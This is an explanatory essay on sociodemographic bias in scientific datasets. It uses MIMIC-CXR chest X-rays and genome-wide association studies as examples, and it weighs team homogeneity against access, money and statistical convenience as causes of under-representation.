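# Sociodemographic bias in scientific datasets and the part played by research teams and data collection

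## How scientific datasets are made and how they can misrepresent people

A scientific dataset is a collection of observations that researchers record themselves or take from existing records to answer questions or build tools. In medicine, most of these observations concern people, such as X-ray images, blood tests, DNA sequences and the outcomes of drug trials. Such datasets describe some groups better than others. *Sociodemographic bias* is a systematic difference in how well data, or a model built from them, represent groups defined by sex, ethnicity, ancestry, age, income or place.

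Machine learning has made this problem more pressing. In machine learning, a program called a *model* learns from examples how to get from an input, such as an image, to an output, such as a diagnosis. The examples are its *training data*, and the answer attached to each example is a *label*. Researchers compare models by scoring them on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test examples. A model may work badly for a group that its training data misrepresent, and this may go unnoticed if the benchmark misrepresents the group too.

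### From an emergency department to a benchmark

MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, is a good dataset to follow from start to finish because its makers documented most of what they did. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, gave two reasons for building it. Radiologists are scarce (Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people in 2015), so a program that reads X-rays could help where no one else is available to read them. Research groups also needed a single large dataset to compare their programs on. Whoever frames the question decides what counts as an input and what counts as an answer, and can get it wrong. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers treat data, warn that a model that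 scores well by relying on incidental patterns can make an ill-conceived task look legitimate.

The team selected patients by searching the hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. It then extracted all their chest X-rays and reports from those years, which yielded 377,110 images from 65,379 patients. The hospital's ethics board waived individual consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the team removed identifying details. Selecting patients from records avoids the familiar problem that people who volunteer for research differ from those who refuse, but it leaves out anyone who went to another hospital or to none. Investigators in a clinical trial have more to decide, because they write the eligibility rules, pick the sites and ask people to join, and any of these steps can shut a group out.

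The next step is measurement. Hospital staff take the images, and how they do so depends partly on the patient's condition. Some patients are too ill to stand for the usual view, and about a third of the MIMIC-CXR images are portable X-rays. The team kept poorly positioned and cropped images because clinical practice produces them. That seems right for a tool meant for clinical practice, but if one group tends to arrive sicker, its images will be harder to read on average.

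The labels were derived from reports that radiologists had written on each X-ray as part of their ordinary work. The radiologists had a summary of the patient's condition and could choose to overlay the patient's demographic details on the screen. Two programs then searched the reports for 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, and sorted each mention into positive, negative or uncertain. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, had one radiologist check 687 reports by hand. About 95% of the programs' detections of mentions of a collapsed lung were correct, but only 38% of their "No Finding" labels were. The 38% probably understates how reliable that label is across the dataset, because the team had deliberately filled the sample with abnormal reports. Only 30 of the 687 were truly clear, whereas the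 programs put a third of the training studies in that category. In the training set, the programs marked pneumonia "uncertain" in more studies (17,789) than they marked it positive (15,769), and anyone who trains a model has to decide what to do with the uncertain ones. Many other datasets rely on *annotators*, people who assign the labels directly. Paullada and colleagues stress that annotation is interpretive work, and that some examples have no single true answer.

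Releasing a dataset involves a trade-off between privacy and scrutiny. The MIMIC-CXR team blacked out suspected identifying text in the images, shifted every patient's dates, and limited access to users who completed a course on research with human subjects and signed an agreement. Outsiders can check how a dataset treats a group only if the records show who belongs to that group. Norori, Hu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care* that income and sexual orientation often cannot be recovered from a biomedical dataset unless someone deliberately recorded them.

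After a dataset is released, developers elsewhere choose the model, the settings and the measure of success. The MIMIC-CXR team had already decided how to divide the data: 64,586 patients for training, 500 for tuning and 293 for the final test. A group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute about 15 people to a test set of that size. Researchers have continued to use the dataset as a benchmark. *Ran Score* (2026), which proposes a way to grade programs that write radiology reports, draws a test set of 3,000 reports from it. *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that interprets chest X-rays, was both trained and tested on it. The training data also included six other public collections, but by the paper's own counts about four in five training images came from the United States. A good score on such a test is evidence that a model can read X-rays from patients like those it trained on, and weaker evidence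 that it can read anyone else's.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

A model may work poorly for a group because the dataset holds too few people from that group, because the measurements work less well on them, or because their labels are wrong more often. These causes can produce identical symptoms. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two invented colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and the problem shrinks when she collects many more pictures of women. The other has a program that rates job candidates and seldom recommends women, and nothing changes when he collects more data on women. His labels were ratings that people had given to past candidates, used as a *proxy label* for their actual ability, and more ratings from the same source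 carried the same prejudice.

Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a perfectly proportional sample will contain few of its members, and a model trained on it will be less reliable for them. The group may therefore need to make up a larger share of the dataset than of the population.

The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, is the standard example of a measurement that works worse on one group. It systematically overestimates oxygen in nonwhite patients, and Norori and colleagues report that Black patients are three times as likely as white patients to have low oxygen that the device fails to detect. Labels can also be less accurate for one group. Suresh and Guttag cite conditions that doctors recognise through self-reported pain. Doctors misdiagnose or miss these conditions more often in women, so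 diagnosis records are a less accurate measure of who has the condition among women than among men. Enlarging a dataset tends to average out random errors, but not errors that depend on the group.

A dataset free of all three faults can still produce an unequal model. HbA1c, the usual blood marker for diabetes, seems to differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. Suresh and Guttag argue that a single formula for predicting diabetes complications may therefore suit no group especially well, even if the dataset includes equal numbers of people from each group.

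### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

Researchers have to sort people into groups before they can say that a dataset under-represents one, and the common categories describe different things. Race is a social designation, historically tied to visible traits such as skin colour. Ethnicity refers to a shared culture, language or origin. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) defines *genetic ancestry* as the paths through a family tree by which a person inherited DNA from particular ancestors. In practice, researchers usually estimate it by comparing a person's genome with those of reference populations.

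People in the same racial or ethnic category can differ widely in genetic ancestry. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) analysed 230,016 genomes from All of Us, a US research programme that recruits people from many backgrounds. They found gradients within each racial and ethnic category rather than separate clusters, and about 93% of the genetic variation lay within the categories. Participants who identified as Black or African American had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry. Those who identified as Hispanic or Latino averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, but the mean Native American share in this group was 46% in California and 17% in New York.

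The categories also differ between countries. Dutch researchers commonly classify people by country of birth and do not use race, while in Brazil the same person may identify differently depending on the social setting. *Narratives before numbers*, a paper on genetic counselling, notes that even within one health system, the category in a medical record may come from the patient or from a clinician's guess.

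The National Academies advise researchers never to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, but accept that racial labels may be appropriate in studies of how racism affects health. For testing whether a pulse oximeter fails on dark skin, ancestry is the wrong variable, and skin tone would be better than race.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose a test set contains 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, and a model gives the correct answer for 95% of A and 70% of B. Its overall accuracy is

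0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%,

which looks excellent. The *subgroup gap*, the difference in performance between the two groups, is 25 percentage points, and the headline figure gives no hint of it. Had the model been wrong about every single person in B, it would still have scored 90.25%. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives 82.5%, a more honest summary if both groups matter equally. The figure for B is also shaky, because it rests on 50 people: by the usual approximation the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 83%. For A the margin is about one and a half points either way.

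Accuracy can also hide a program's failure to detect disease. If 80% of the people in a dataset are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 80% accurate but finds no disease. Researchers therefore report other measures, and they compute each one separately for each group to look for bias.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. If 100 people in group B have pneumonia and the model flags 80 of them, its sensitivity for B is 80%. The *false negative rate* is the share it misses, here the remaining 20%.

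*AUC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. *Calibration* measures how closely the model's predicted probabilities match the observed rates of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people to whom it assigns a 20% risk should turn out to be ill.

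These measures can disagree. If a model scores everyone in group B slightly too low, the AUC for B doesn't change, because the order of people within B stays the same. But the predicted probabilities for B are too low, and if doctors act on every score above one fixed cut-off, more of B's sick patients fall below it, so sensitivity drops. A claim that a model is equally good for two groups therefore means little without the name of the measure. All of these measures also compare the model's output with the labels, so if the labels are wrong more often for B, the model can look better or worse than it is.

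### Under-represented compared with whom?

*Under-representation* means that a group's share of a dataset is smaller than its share of a reference population. For studies of a disease, researchers often use the *participation-to-prevalence ratio*, which is a group's share of participants divided by its share of people with the condition. If women are 30% of the participants in a trial and 50% of the patients, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, follow a common convention that treats 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate, to allow for chance and ordinary fluctuation. Across the 1,079 trials they studied, the median ratio for women was 0.66 in coronary heart disease and 1.44 in obesity.

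The ratio for one sex can be close to the band even when a trial enrolls only that sex. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, found two osteoporosis trials that enrolled only women, who make up 82% of new US patients. The ratio is 1.22 for women, barely outside the band, and zero for men, who make up nearly a fifth of these patients.

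The choice of denominator matters more. Women account for 19% of new HIV infections in the United States and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Zaaijer and Groen. An HIV trial with 40% women would thus have a ratio of 2.1 by the US figure and 0.63 by the sub-Saharan one. Zaaijer and Groen acknowledge that patient counts are also imperfect. Women see doctors more often than men, which can inflate their share of recorded cases. For heart disease, doctors long relied on criteria drawn from male patients, so the records may miss women who are ill.

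Whether MIMIC-CXR under-represents anyone also depends on the population it is compared with. It under-represents practically no one among patients who had chest X-rays in that Boston emergency department in those years, since it was meant to include them all. The population of the United States would be harder to represent, and the population of the world harder still. If the intended users include clinics in Rwanda, where a shortage of radiologists helped to motivate the project, then the people who matter most are almost entirely missing from the dataset.

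There are three rival explanations for why such faults arise and persist. The first is that *homogeneous teams*, whose members share most of the sociodemographic traits in question, overlook people unlike themselves. Norori and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity in engineering and biomedical teams can reproduce unconscious bias. The second is that access, money and convenience lead researchers of any background to study the people whose records or blood samples they can get. The third is that flawed labels and instruments do more harm than unbalanced samples, and would still do harm in a dataset with exactly the right mix of people.

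## The view that homogeneous research teams cause the bias

Anyone who builds a dataset about people makes hundreds of small decisions, most of which feel like common sense. Those who blame homogeneous teams for bias think it starts with these decisions, because what seems obvious to people depends partly on the lives they have led. Team members who have led similar lives will tend to find the same things obvious, so their shared assumptions go into the data without anyone having argued for them.

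### From the team to the data

The bias begins with the choice of question, since researchers often work on problems they have met in their own lives. The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* (2021), an article by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, gives two examples. Linda Griffith, a biological engineer at MIT, studies endometriosis, a painful and often misdiagnosed condition that she has. Patricia Bath invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be blind. If nobody on any team has a reason to ask about a condition, nobody collects data on it, so there is no dataset to rebalance later.

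The team then has to find people who are willing to talk to it. In *Stronger Objectivity for Sciences From Below*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (2019) recalls that male anthropologists studying hunter-gatherers interviewed and observed only men, partly because custom often forbade women to speak to men outside their families. The men they interviewed often knew little about what women did. Women gathered and caught most of the daily food, which was seeds, berries, roots and small animals, but the anthropologists concluded that hunting fed these societies. Medical researchers face a milder version of the problem when they recruit patients who speak another language or distrust the hospital. On this view, a team with members from the community in question should find it easier to recruit participants.

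On this view, a team's assumptions also affect whom it excludes from a study. Harding says that medical researchers used to think of women's bodies as men's bodies with a different reproductive system and a smaller frame. A team that believes this would see a men-only study as good design, because it avoids the complications of pregnancy and hormonal cycles and its results should apply to women anyway. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019) notes that researchers relied heavily on male animals and male volunteers even for diseases that affect both sexes.

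Categories and labels also reflect assumptions. Economists' definition of "work" long excluded housework, childcare and much part-time and seasonal labour. A survey that used this definition could record every answer correctly and still miss much of the work women did. Biomedical datasets involve similar decisions, such as which symptoms count as typical of a disease and whether the admission form has a box for ethnicity.

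Finally, a performance gap between groups stays hidden until someone thinks to score each group separately. Holders of this view expect people to think of this more readily if they belong to the affected group or have watched a relative go through a misdiagnosis. If nobody thinks of it, the team releases the dataset, other developers adopt it as a benchmark, and models with the same fault keep getting good scores.

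### Why good methods do not catch the problem

Science has safeguards against personal bias, so defenders of this view must explain why those safeguards fail here. Their best explanation comes from two philosophers who wrote about science in general, long before medical AI became a concern.

Helen Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. For instance, the data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis is about causes. Scientists bridge the gap with background assumptions, and the same data can support different hypotheses under different assumptions. Hospital records with fewer cases of heart disease among women are evidence that women have less of it only if doctors recognise it equally well in both sexes, and the records alone cannot show whether they do.

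A scientist working alone has trouble checking such assumptions, since they do not feel like assumptions. Longino therefore locates objectivity in the community, particularly in criticism among scientists with different points of view. She sets four conditions. The community must have public venues for criticism, and it must change its beliefs in response rather than merely tolerate the critics. It must also have shared standards, so that criticism bears on its goals, and grant equality of intellectual authority, so that a consensus reflects argument rather than power or the exclusion of dissenters. Longino argues that a community which arbitrarily excludes a point of view damages its own knowledge, apart from any unfairness to those excluded. She does not mean that an untrained person's opinion should count as much as an expert's on every technical matter. Where the conditions hold, no set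 of assumptions "dominates simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility".

Harding argues that replication, the usual test of a scientific result, does not expose assumptions that both laboratories share. If the second laboratory gets a different answer, the difference may reveal something that the first took for granted. If both take the same thing for granted, they will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. She therefore criticised studies that already met the best standards of their disciplines. She names the homogeneity of research communities as the main problem, and attributes it to both who gets in and how training changes them. Her remedy, *strong objectivity*, is to begin research from the daily lives of people whom the dominant groups have excluded, because those people can see things that the dominant groups cannot or will not.

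Longino asks for many viewpoints and fair rules of argument, whereas Harding rejects "mere diversity" as a goal and sees no need to invite white supremacists into the laboratory for the sake of variety. Harding also denies that only Latinas can do research that begins from the lives of Latinas, or that members of an oppressed group are always right about it. Her position therefore differs from the popular view that a more diverse staff is enough. If disciplinary training makes people alike, a newcomer may already share her colleagues' blind spot by the time she has any say in how a study is designed.

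Messeri and Crockett extend the worry to AI tools in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They observe that scientists are drawn to these tools as a way to overcome human shortcomings and make research more productive and objective. They warn that the tools may foster scientific monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest, while scientists believe they understand more than they do. In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri distinguished between narrowing the questions to those AI can answer and narrowing who does the thinking. She said AI tools have a standpoint of their own, so replacing human thinkers with them removes human variety. By this reasoning, if a thousand laboratories label their records with the same language model, all the labels reflect one standpoint. Messeri and Crockett argue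 for their warning but do not measure how far any such narrowing has gone.

None of this requires anyone to be prejudiced. Harding says outright that most scientists mean well. A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose a dataset has a flaw that any one researcher has a 20% chance of noticing. If ten researchers differ enough in experience for their chances to be independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is

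1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the ten all miss the same things, it stays at 20%. The members of the two teams are equally careful and well-meaning. Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes. The differences between members also have to be relevant to the flaw. For example, ten people of different ethnicities who all trained at the same hospital may all believe that its records are complete.

### Who the researchers are

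*Who does the fairness in health AI community represent?* (Alberto, Alberto and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal as *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* (2024), is often quoted on how alike research teams are. It covers people who study fairness in medical AI. The researchers searched three databases in December 2022, kept 375 of the 1,614 papers they found, and looked up all 1,984 authors. By their count, 64% were white, 27% Asian, 4.5% Black and 3.7% Hispanic. Women made up 40% of all authors but under a third of last authors, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. About 82% of authors came from high-income countries, and nine people came from low-income ones.

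White authors are heavily over-represented compared with the world population. Compared with the population of the United States, where half the authors come from, the under-representation of Black and Hispanic authors is more striking. The classification is shaky. When researchers had not stated their race or gender, the team relied on web pages, memberships and finally photographs, and it calls the resulting information unreliable and inconsistent. It left out people who did not fit its preset categories, such as those who identify as multiracial or nonbinary.

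The abstract of the 2023 version says that papers with more male authors were more likely to be cited, but in the regression analysis neither the share of women nor the share of white authors predicted citations or funding. Only the year of publication predicted citations. The team cites Harding in support of the claim that science needs as much diversity of authorship as possible, but her own position is more demanding. Most importantly, the study only counted authors by demographic group and did not examine whether their backgrounds had any bearing on the data they used or the biases they found.

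*Diversity in the medical research ecosystem* (Charpignon, Matos and colleagues, 2025) covers medicine as a whole and uses a much larger sample of 49,764 articles by 151,536 authors, published between 2007 and 2022 in five leading medical journals. On average, a third of a paper's authors were women. In 86.6% of teams, every author worked at an institution in a high-income country, and in 3.9% every author worked in a poorer one, so fewer than one team in ten mixed the two. Papers with at least one author from a poorer country were also more likely to have two or more women (49% against 38%), and the researchers conclude that diversity of one kind promotes diversity of others. Long author lists would produce some of this pattern by themselves, because they are more likely to include both an author from a poorer country and at least two women. The researchers inferred gender from first names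 and location from affiliation, so a Kenyan doctor employed in Boston counts as an author from a high-income country.

People from groups with few researchers tend not to be spread across many teams, which makes their low numbers matter more. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* (Mishra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the mix of authors on each of nearly 900,000 biomedical papers from 1991 to 2014 with the mix expected by chance, estimated by randomly reshuffling authors among papers with the same year and number of authors. Real teams were markedly less mixed by ethnicity than the shuffled ones and somewhat less mixed by gender, though both kinds of diversity grew over the period. Mishra and colleagues call this homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, but the comparison cannot separate preference from opportunity. The shuffle did not hold country constant,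 and scientists in Seoul are likely to write papers with other Koreans whatever their preferences. Ethnicity and gender were again guessed from names.

Their paper also gives reason to doubt one popular argument for diverse teams, that they do more influential work. When the analysis controlled for the journal, the authors' earlier citations and other factors, mixed gender was still associated with more citations for most teams, but mixed ethnicity was associated with fewer. Citations are little guide to whether a dataset represents people well, so the finding does not weaken the case that homogeneous teams cause bias, but that case needs its own evidence.

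*Whose fairness?* (2026) finds that research on AI bias is concentrated in a small set of countries, institutions and authors, with the United States well ahead. Part of the reason may be resources rather than attitudes. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and traced the growing share of large firms and elite universities partly to their access to computing power. They also found that historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions were under-represented at the top AI conferences. If money decides who can take part, a team's make-up is partly a result of resources as well as a possible cause of bias.

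All these figures describe who does the research, but the argument also depends on evidence that different people would have done it differently. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has complained that work on women in AI tends to assume that they would. A little direct evidence comes from British computer science. The Conversation's *AI is in danger of becoming too male* reports a comparison of papers on machine learning and the social side of computing. Papers with at least one female author were more applied, and words such as "fairness", "health" and "gender" were more prominent in them. A comparison of vocabulary cannot show whether women changed the direction of the work or joined projects that were already going in that direction.

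### Women inventors and women's health

The best evidence on that point comes from patents. Koning, Samila and Ferguson's *Who do we invent for?* (2021) covers more than 440,000 American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. All-women teams were 35% more likely than all-men teams to produce inventions focused on women's health, according to IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021). Teams with at least as many women as men produced only 6.3% of the patents in 1976 and 16.2% in 2010. Koning estimates that if women and men had been equally represented among inventors throughout the period, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%.

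In the 2019 working paper, the researchers inferred inventors' gender from their names, accepting a name only if it belonged to one sex at least 95% of the time. They then ran the opening text of each patent through a program that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research, and recorded whether it added the tag "Female" or "Male". The female tag was added to 12.8% of patents. Having a woman on a patent's team raised that share by 2.5 percentage points, or about a fifth, after controlling for year, team size and broad field. The male tag became only 0.4 points more common, so women were not simply doing more research in which sex mattered.

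At most a third of the association between female inventors and inventions for women arises because women cluster in fields such as gynaecology, where any inventor would produce inventions for women. Koning and colleagues tested this by comparing patents within ever narrower disease categories, down to the level that separates atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, two disorders of the heart's rhythm. The rest of the association reflects women and men producing different inventions for the same disease.

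Women's authority within the team also mattered. Patents that listed a woman first, which the researchers took as a sign that she led the work, were 27% more likely to get a female tag, and those that listed a woman further down were 14% more likely. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, looked at whole research areas. Where the share of women inventors rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points, but only if the women led their teams. This is what one would expect from Longino's condition of equal authority, and it is a problem for the idea that increasing the number of women is enough to fix the bias.

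Koning and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make direct causal claims, which would require an outside event that changed the number of women inventors and nothing else. They checked whether rising demand for women's treatments could explain the pattern, using surgical patents as a gauge of demand for drugs, and the association held. A more serious limitation here is that the study covers patents rather than datasets. It shows that a team's composition is associated with the problems it takes up, which is only the first step in explaining how homogeneous teams might bias datasets. It leaves open whether women inventors recruit different patients or label them differently, although Koning does report that they are more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently.

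### What developers notice

Evidence on the later links is thinner. For *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) interviewed 25 professionals who build AI systems at one software company with headquarters in Brazil. They asked them, for 17 to 35 minutes each, which warning signs of bias they look for. They also read the company's internal discussions and examined test documents from one project. The researchers arrived at six warning signs, to which they applied the programmers' word "smell", meaning a pattern in code that hints at deeper trouble. Four are technical, including unbalanced data and the habit of trusting one overall accuracy score. The other two concern people: developers who forget how varied their users are, and homogeneous team composition.

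Interview participants described how homogeneous teams might cause bias. One thought that people who have not lived through a situation may lack the sensitivity to check whether the team is overlooking something. Another said that a computer vision team with no Black, Indigenous or LGBT members can still learn what those users need, but with much more effort and cost. This claim is weaker and more believable than the claim that such a team cannot learn it at all. Participants counted professional background and expertise, as well as demographic traits, as part of a team's diversity.

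However, the study is weak evidence that homogeneous teams cause bias. It records what developers believe. The researchers did not compare mixed teams with homogeneous ones or measure any system's errors. They chose participants partly by availability and partly by referral, and sought out people from under-represented groups, who may have thought more about the subject than most of their colleagues. The questions were about bias from the start. None of the projects was identified as medical. They were a sign-language translator, a model of industrial processes for an oil and gas company, a trial of language models in education, and a robot that applies lipstick. The researchers call their list preliminary, and it offers reasonable hypotheses for others to test.

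### What should happen if the view is right

If homogeneous research teams cause the bias, changing who is on a team should change the data. Trials led by women should enrol more women, annotators from different groups should give different labels to the same examples, and programmers from different groups should build models that make different mistakes. Researchers have looked for each of these effects.

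The philosophers' more specific version implies that the effect should be larger where newcomers have the authority to change the design, and smaller where team members have all had the same training. The effect should also be limited to the traits that newcomers bring, so adding women to a team would do little by itself for patients in rural Africa. The fairest test would give two differently composed teams the same budget and the same access to patients. If they produced much the same dataset, the bias would have to come from something other than the team's composition.

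## The view that access, money and convenience decide who is sampled

People who attribute the bias to access expect the two teams to produce much the same dataset, because whose data either team can get depends largely on money, law and statistics.

Genetics is the strongest example for this view. A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) scans many people's genomes for variants statistically linked to a trait, such as height or diabetes. Most variants have tiny effects, so researchers need very large numbers of people, and few places have recruited that many.

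### Where the large cohorts are

Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging genomics’ greatest challenge*, cite a 2022 estimate that 72% of GWAS participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, but a company there, deCODE Genetics, began collecting their DNA in the 1990s and could combine it with good health records and family trees. A preference among researchers for studying people like themselves can hardly explain Iceland's place on the list, since few of the world's geneticists are Icelandic. High-income countries have about 17% of the world's population and have supplied 84% of GWAS participants, according to *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies* (2026).

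The British data come largely from UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Mills and Rahal (2019), in *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies*, report that 94.23% of the 488,377 participants with genetic data are white. *UK Biobank*, a review of the project's use in neurology, notes that the shares of ethnic minorities matched those in the same age group in Britain at the time. Even unbiased recruiters would have ended up with a similar mix unless they had deliberately recruited extra people from minorities. The sample is skewed when researchers use these volunteers from a mostly white country to study human genetics in general.

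Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, say that researchers rely on UK Biobank because no one has developed African datasets to the same extent. On this view, a team in Lagos would apply to UK Biobank, as a team in London would, because there is no equivalent African dataset.

### Why researchers keep returning to the same people

Reusing a cohort costs a tiny fraction of what building one does. UK Biobank's own list of publications has passed 20,000 entries. The team that runs the GWAS Catalog, a public database of published results, found UK Biobank in 13% of publications, probably because its health data are detailed and easy to get (Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues, 2024, *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*). FinnGen, a Finnish project, came second with about 2% of publications since 2020. UK Biobank's share of individual analyses is higher, at 28%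 (30,800 of 108,850), because one publication can report thousands of analyses.

Most of this work draws on the roughly 425,000 UK Biobank participants labelled White British. Corpas and colleagues say that researchers regularly exclude the 35,000 or so participants they class as non-European. *A framework for research into continental ancestry groups of the UK Biobank* reports 78,296 participants not classed as "white British", a larger group that includes white people from other countries. Of the publications that use UK Biobank, 71% include only people labelled European, as do 83% of the individual analyses.

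*Alcohol consumption and risk of cancer* uses genetic variants to test whether drinking causes cancer. Its UK Biobank analysis covers 367,643 people of European ancestry and leaves out participants of other ancestries. The paper explains in one sentence that there are relatively few participants from any other specific ancestry group, which shows how routine the exclusion is.

There is a statistical reason for doing this. For a measured trait such as height, the expected strength of the signal from one variant is approximately

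z ≈ √(N × v),

where N is the number of people and v is the share of the variation in the trait that the variant accounts for. A GWAS tests so many variants that researchers usually demand a z of about 5.45, which chance alone would produce about once in 20 million tests. Consider a variant that accounts for 0.01% of the variation. With 425,000 people the expected z is 6.5, and the study has about an 86% chance of detecting the variant. With 35,000 people the expected z is 1.9 and the chance is about one in 6,000, and those 35,000 people belong to several ancestry groups that a careful analyst would want to examine separately.

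Pooling everyone would raise the chance from 86% to about 91%, assuming that the variant is equally common and has the same effect in all groups. Analysts have to weigh that small gain against a risk of false results. If a variant is more common in a group whose diet raises their blood pressure, the variant may seem to raise blood pressure in a pooled analysis even though it has no effect. Analysts can correct for this statistically, but analysing a single group is easier, and the White British group is by far the largest.

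Career incentives also favor studying the groups that are easiest to sample. Pomales-Matos and colleagues note that larger samples have yielded more statistically significant associations, and more associations give researchers more to report. Researchers who study people of African ancestry often have samples too small to support the same analyses. Cerezo and colleagues say that some researchers with data on several ancestries drop the smaller groups before publication because of concerns about statistical power. The Catalog's curators provide at least one opposing incentive by giving priority to studies of non-European groups as well as to large studies, but it seems weak compared with the prospect of having more findings to report.

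### Distrust

Some people refuse to take part because of what researchers have done in the past. Corpas and colleagues give two American examples. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. In 1951 doctors took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient, and researchers around the world used them without her consent. A team that sends the same invitation to every community may therefore get more refusals from some, whatever the demographic make-up of the team.

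It is hard to say how much of the gap distrust explains. According to *Advancing equity in human genomics through tissue-specific multi-ancestry molecular data*, biobanks do not represent the general population even in countries as diverse as the United States and Britain. The paper attributes this first to scientists' failure to engage with diverse communities and second to those communities' mistrust, but measures neither. A different team might correct the failure to engage, so distrust only partly supports the access view. Distrust also cannot explain the exclusions from UK Biobank, since everyone in that dataset had already agreed to take part.

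### How the European share has changed

Researchers have counted GWAS participants by ancestry since 2009. Since March 2020 most have relied on the GWAS Diversity Monitor, a website that Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science built to track these counts.

| Date | European share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 96% | participants in GWAS to that date | Corpas and colleagues |
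| 2016 | 81% | participants in GWAS to that date | Corpas and colleagues |
| March 2020 | 89.31% | all participants, when the Monitor launched | Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science |
| 2021 | 86% | participants | Corpas and colleagues |
| 2023 | 86.5% | apparently the Monitor's figure for that year alone | Corpas and colleagues |
| September 2024 | 94.48% | the Monitor's running total | Corpas and colleagues |
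| Mid-2025 | 90.53% | all participants | Pomales-Matos and colleagues |

The fall between 2009 and 2016 came mostly from more studies in Asia. Mills and Rahal, who later created the Monitor, predicted in 2019 that diversity might decline again once researchers could use all of UK Biobank. The later figures are broadly consistent with their prediction. More GWAS now study other populations, but more also reuse data from the same Europeans. People labelled African, not counting African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans, made up 0.47% of participants in 2023, although Africa has more than a sixth of the world's population.

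The 86% figure still appears in a 2026 review, Navoly's *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, as the share of published studies based on people of European ancestry. *Genetic heterogeneity in cardiovascular disease across ancestries* dates the same percentage to 2021. The 90.53% in the table is more recent.

The figures fluctuate partly because of how the Monitor counts participants. Each week, the GWAS Catalog's software searches newly published papers and picks out about 40 candidates, of which around 15 qualify. Curators record how many people each study analysed and how its authors described them. They then group more than 250 descriptions, from self-reported ethnicity to genetic similarity, under broad labels such as "European" or "African". The Monitor adds up the participants in all the studies, so a person whose DNA features in 100 studies counts 100 times. The United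 Kingdom had 3,675.9 million participants in 2021 by this method, about 55 times its population.

Counting participants again in every study raises the share of groups whose cohorts are studied more often. Suppose the world has only two cohorts, one of 400,000 Europeans and one of 100,000 Africans, so that Europeans are 80% of the people. If researchers run ten studies on the European cohort and one on the African cohort, the count is 4,000,000 to 100,000, and the European share rises to 97.6% even though the people are the same. Adding a second African cohort of the same size, studied once, would lower that share only to 95.2%.

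For this reason, Corpas and colleagues caution that double counting may make diversity look worse than it is. Their 86.5% for 2023 is not a reliable figure for the share without duplicates, because the chart behind it seems to show the studies of a single year, which can also count the same people more than once. For the same reason, the two figures do not show that the European share rose by eight points between 2023 and September 2024. The apparent improvement between September 2024 and mid-2025 may also reflect a difference in what the two papers included. The Leverhulme Centre has itself reported a share as high as 95.67%.

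The running total is still the best guide to whose DNA the published findings rest on, and so to where predictions from those findings are likely to be less reliable. If geneticists have studied a thousand traits in Britons and ten in Kenyans, they know far more about the genetics of Britons, and a count that includes every study reflects that. The figure for a single year is better for judging whether current research is changing course. Neither figure shows how many different people of each ancestry have given DNA, which would require combining the cohorts and counting each person only once.

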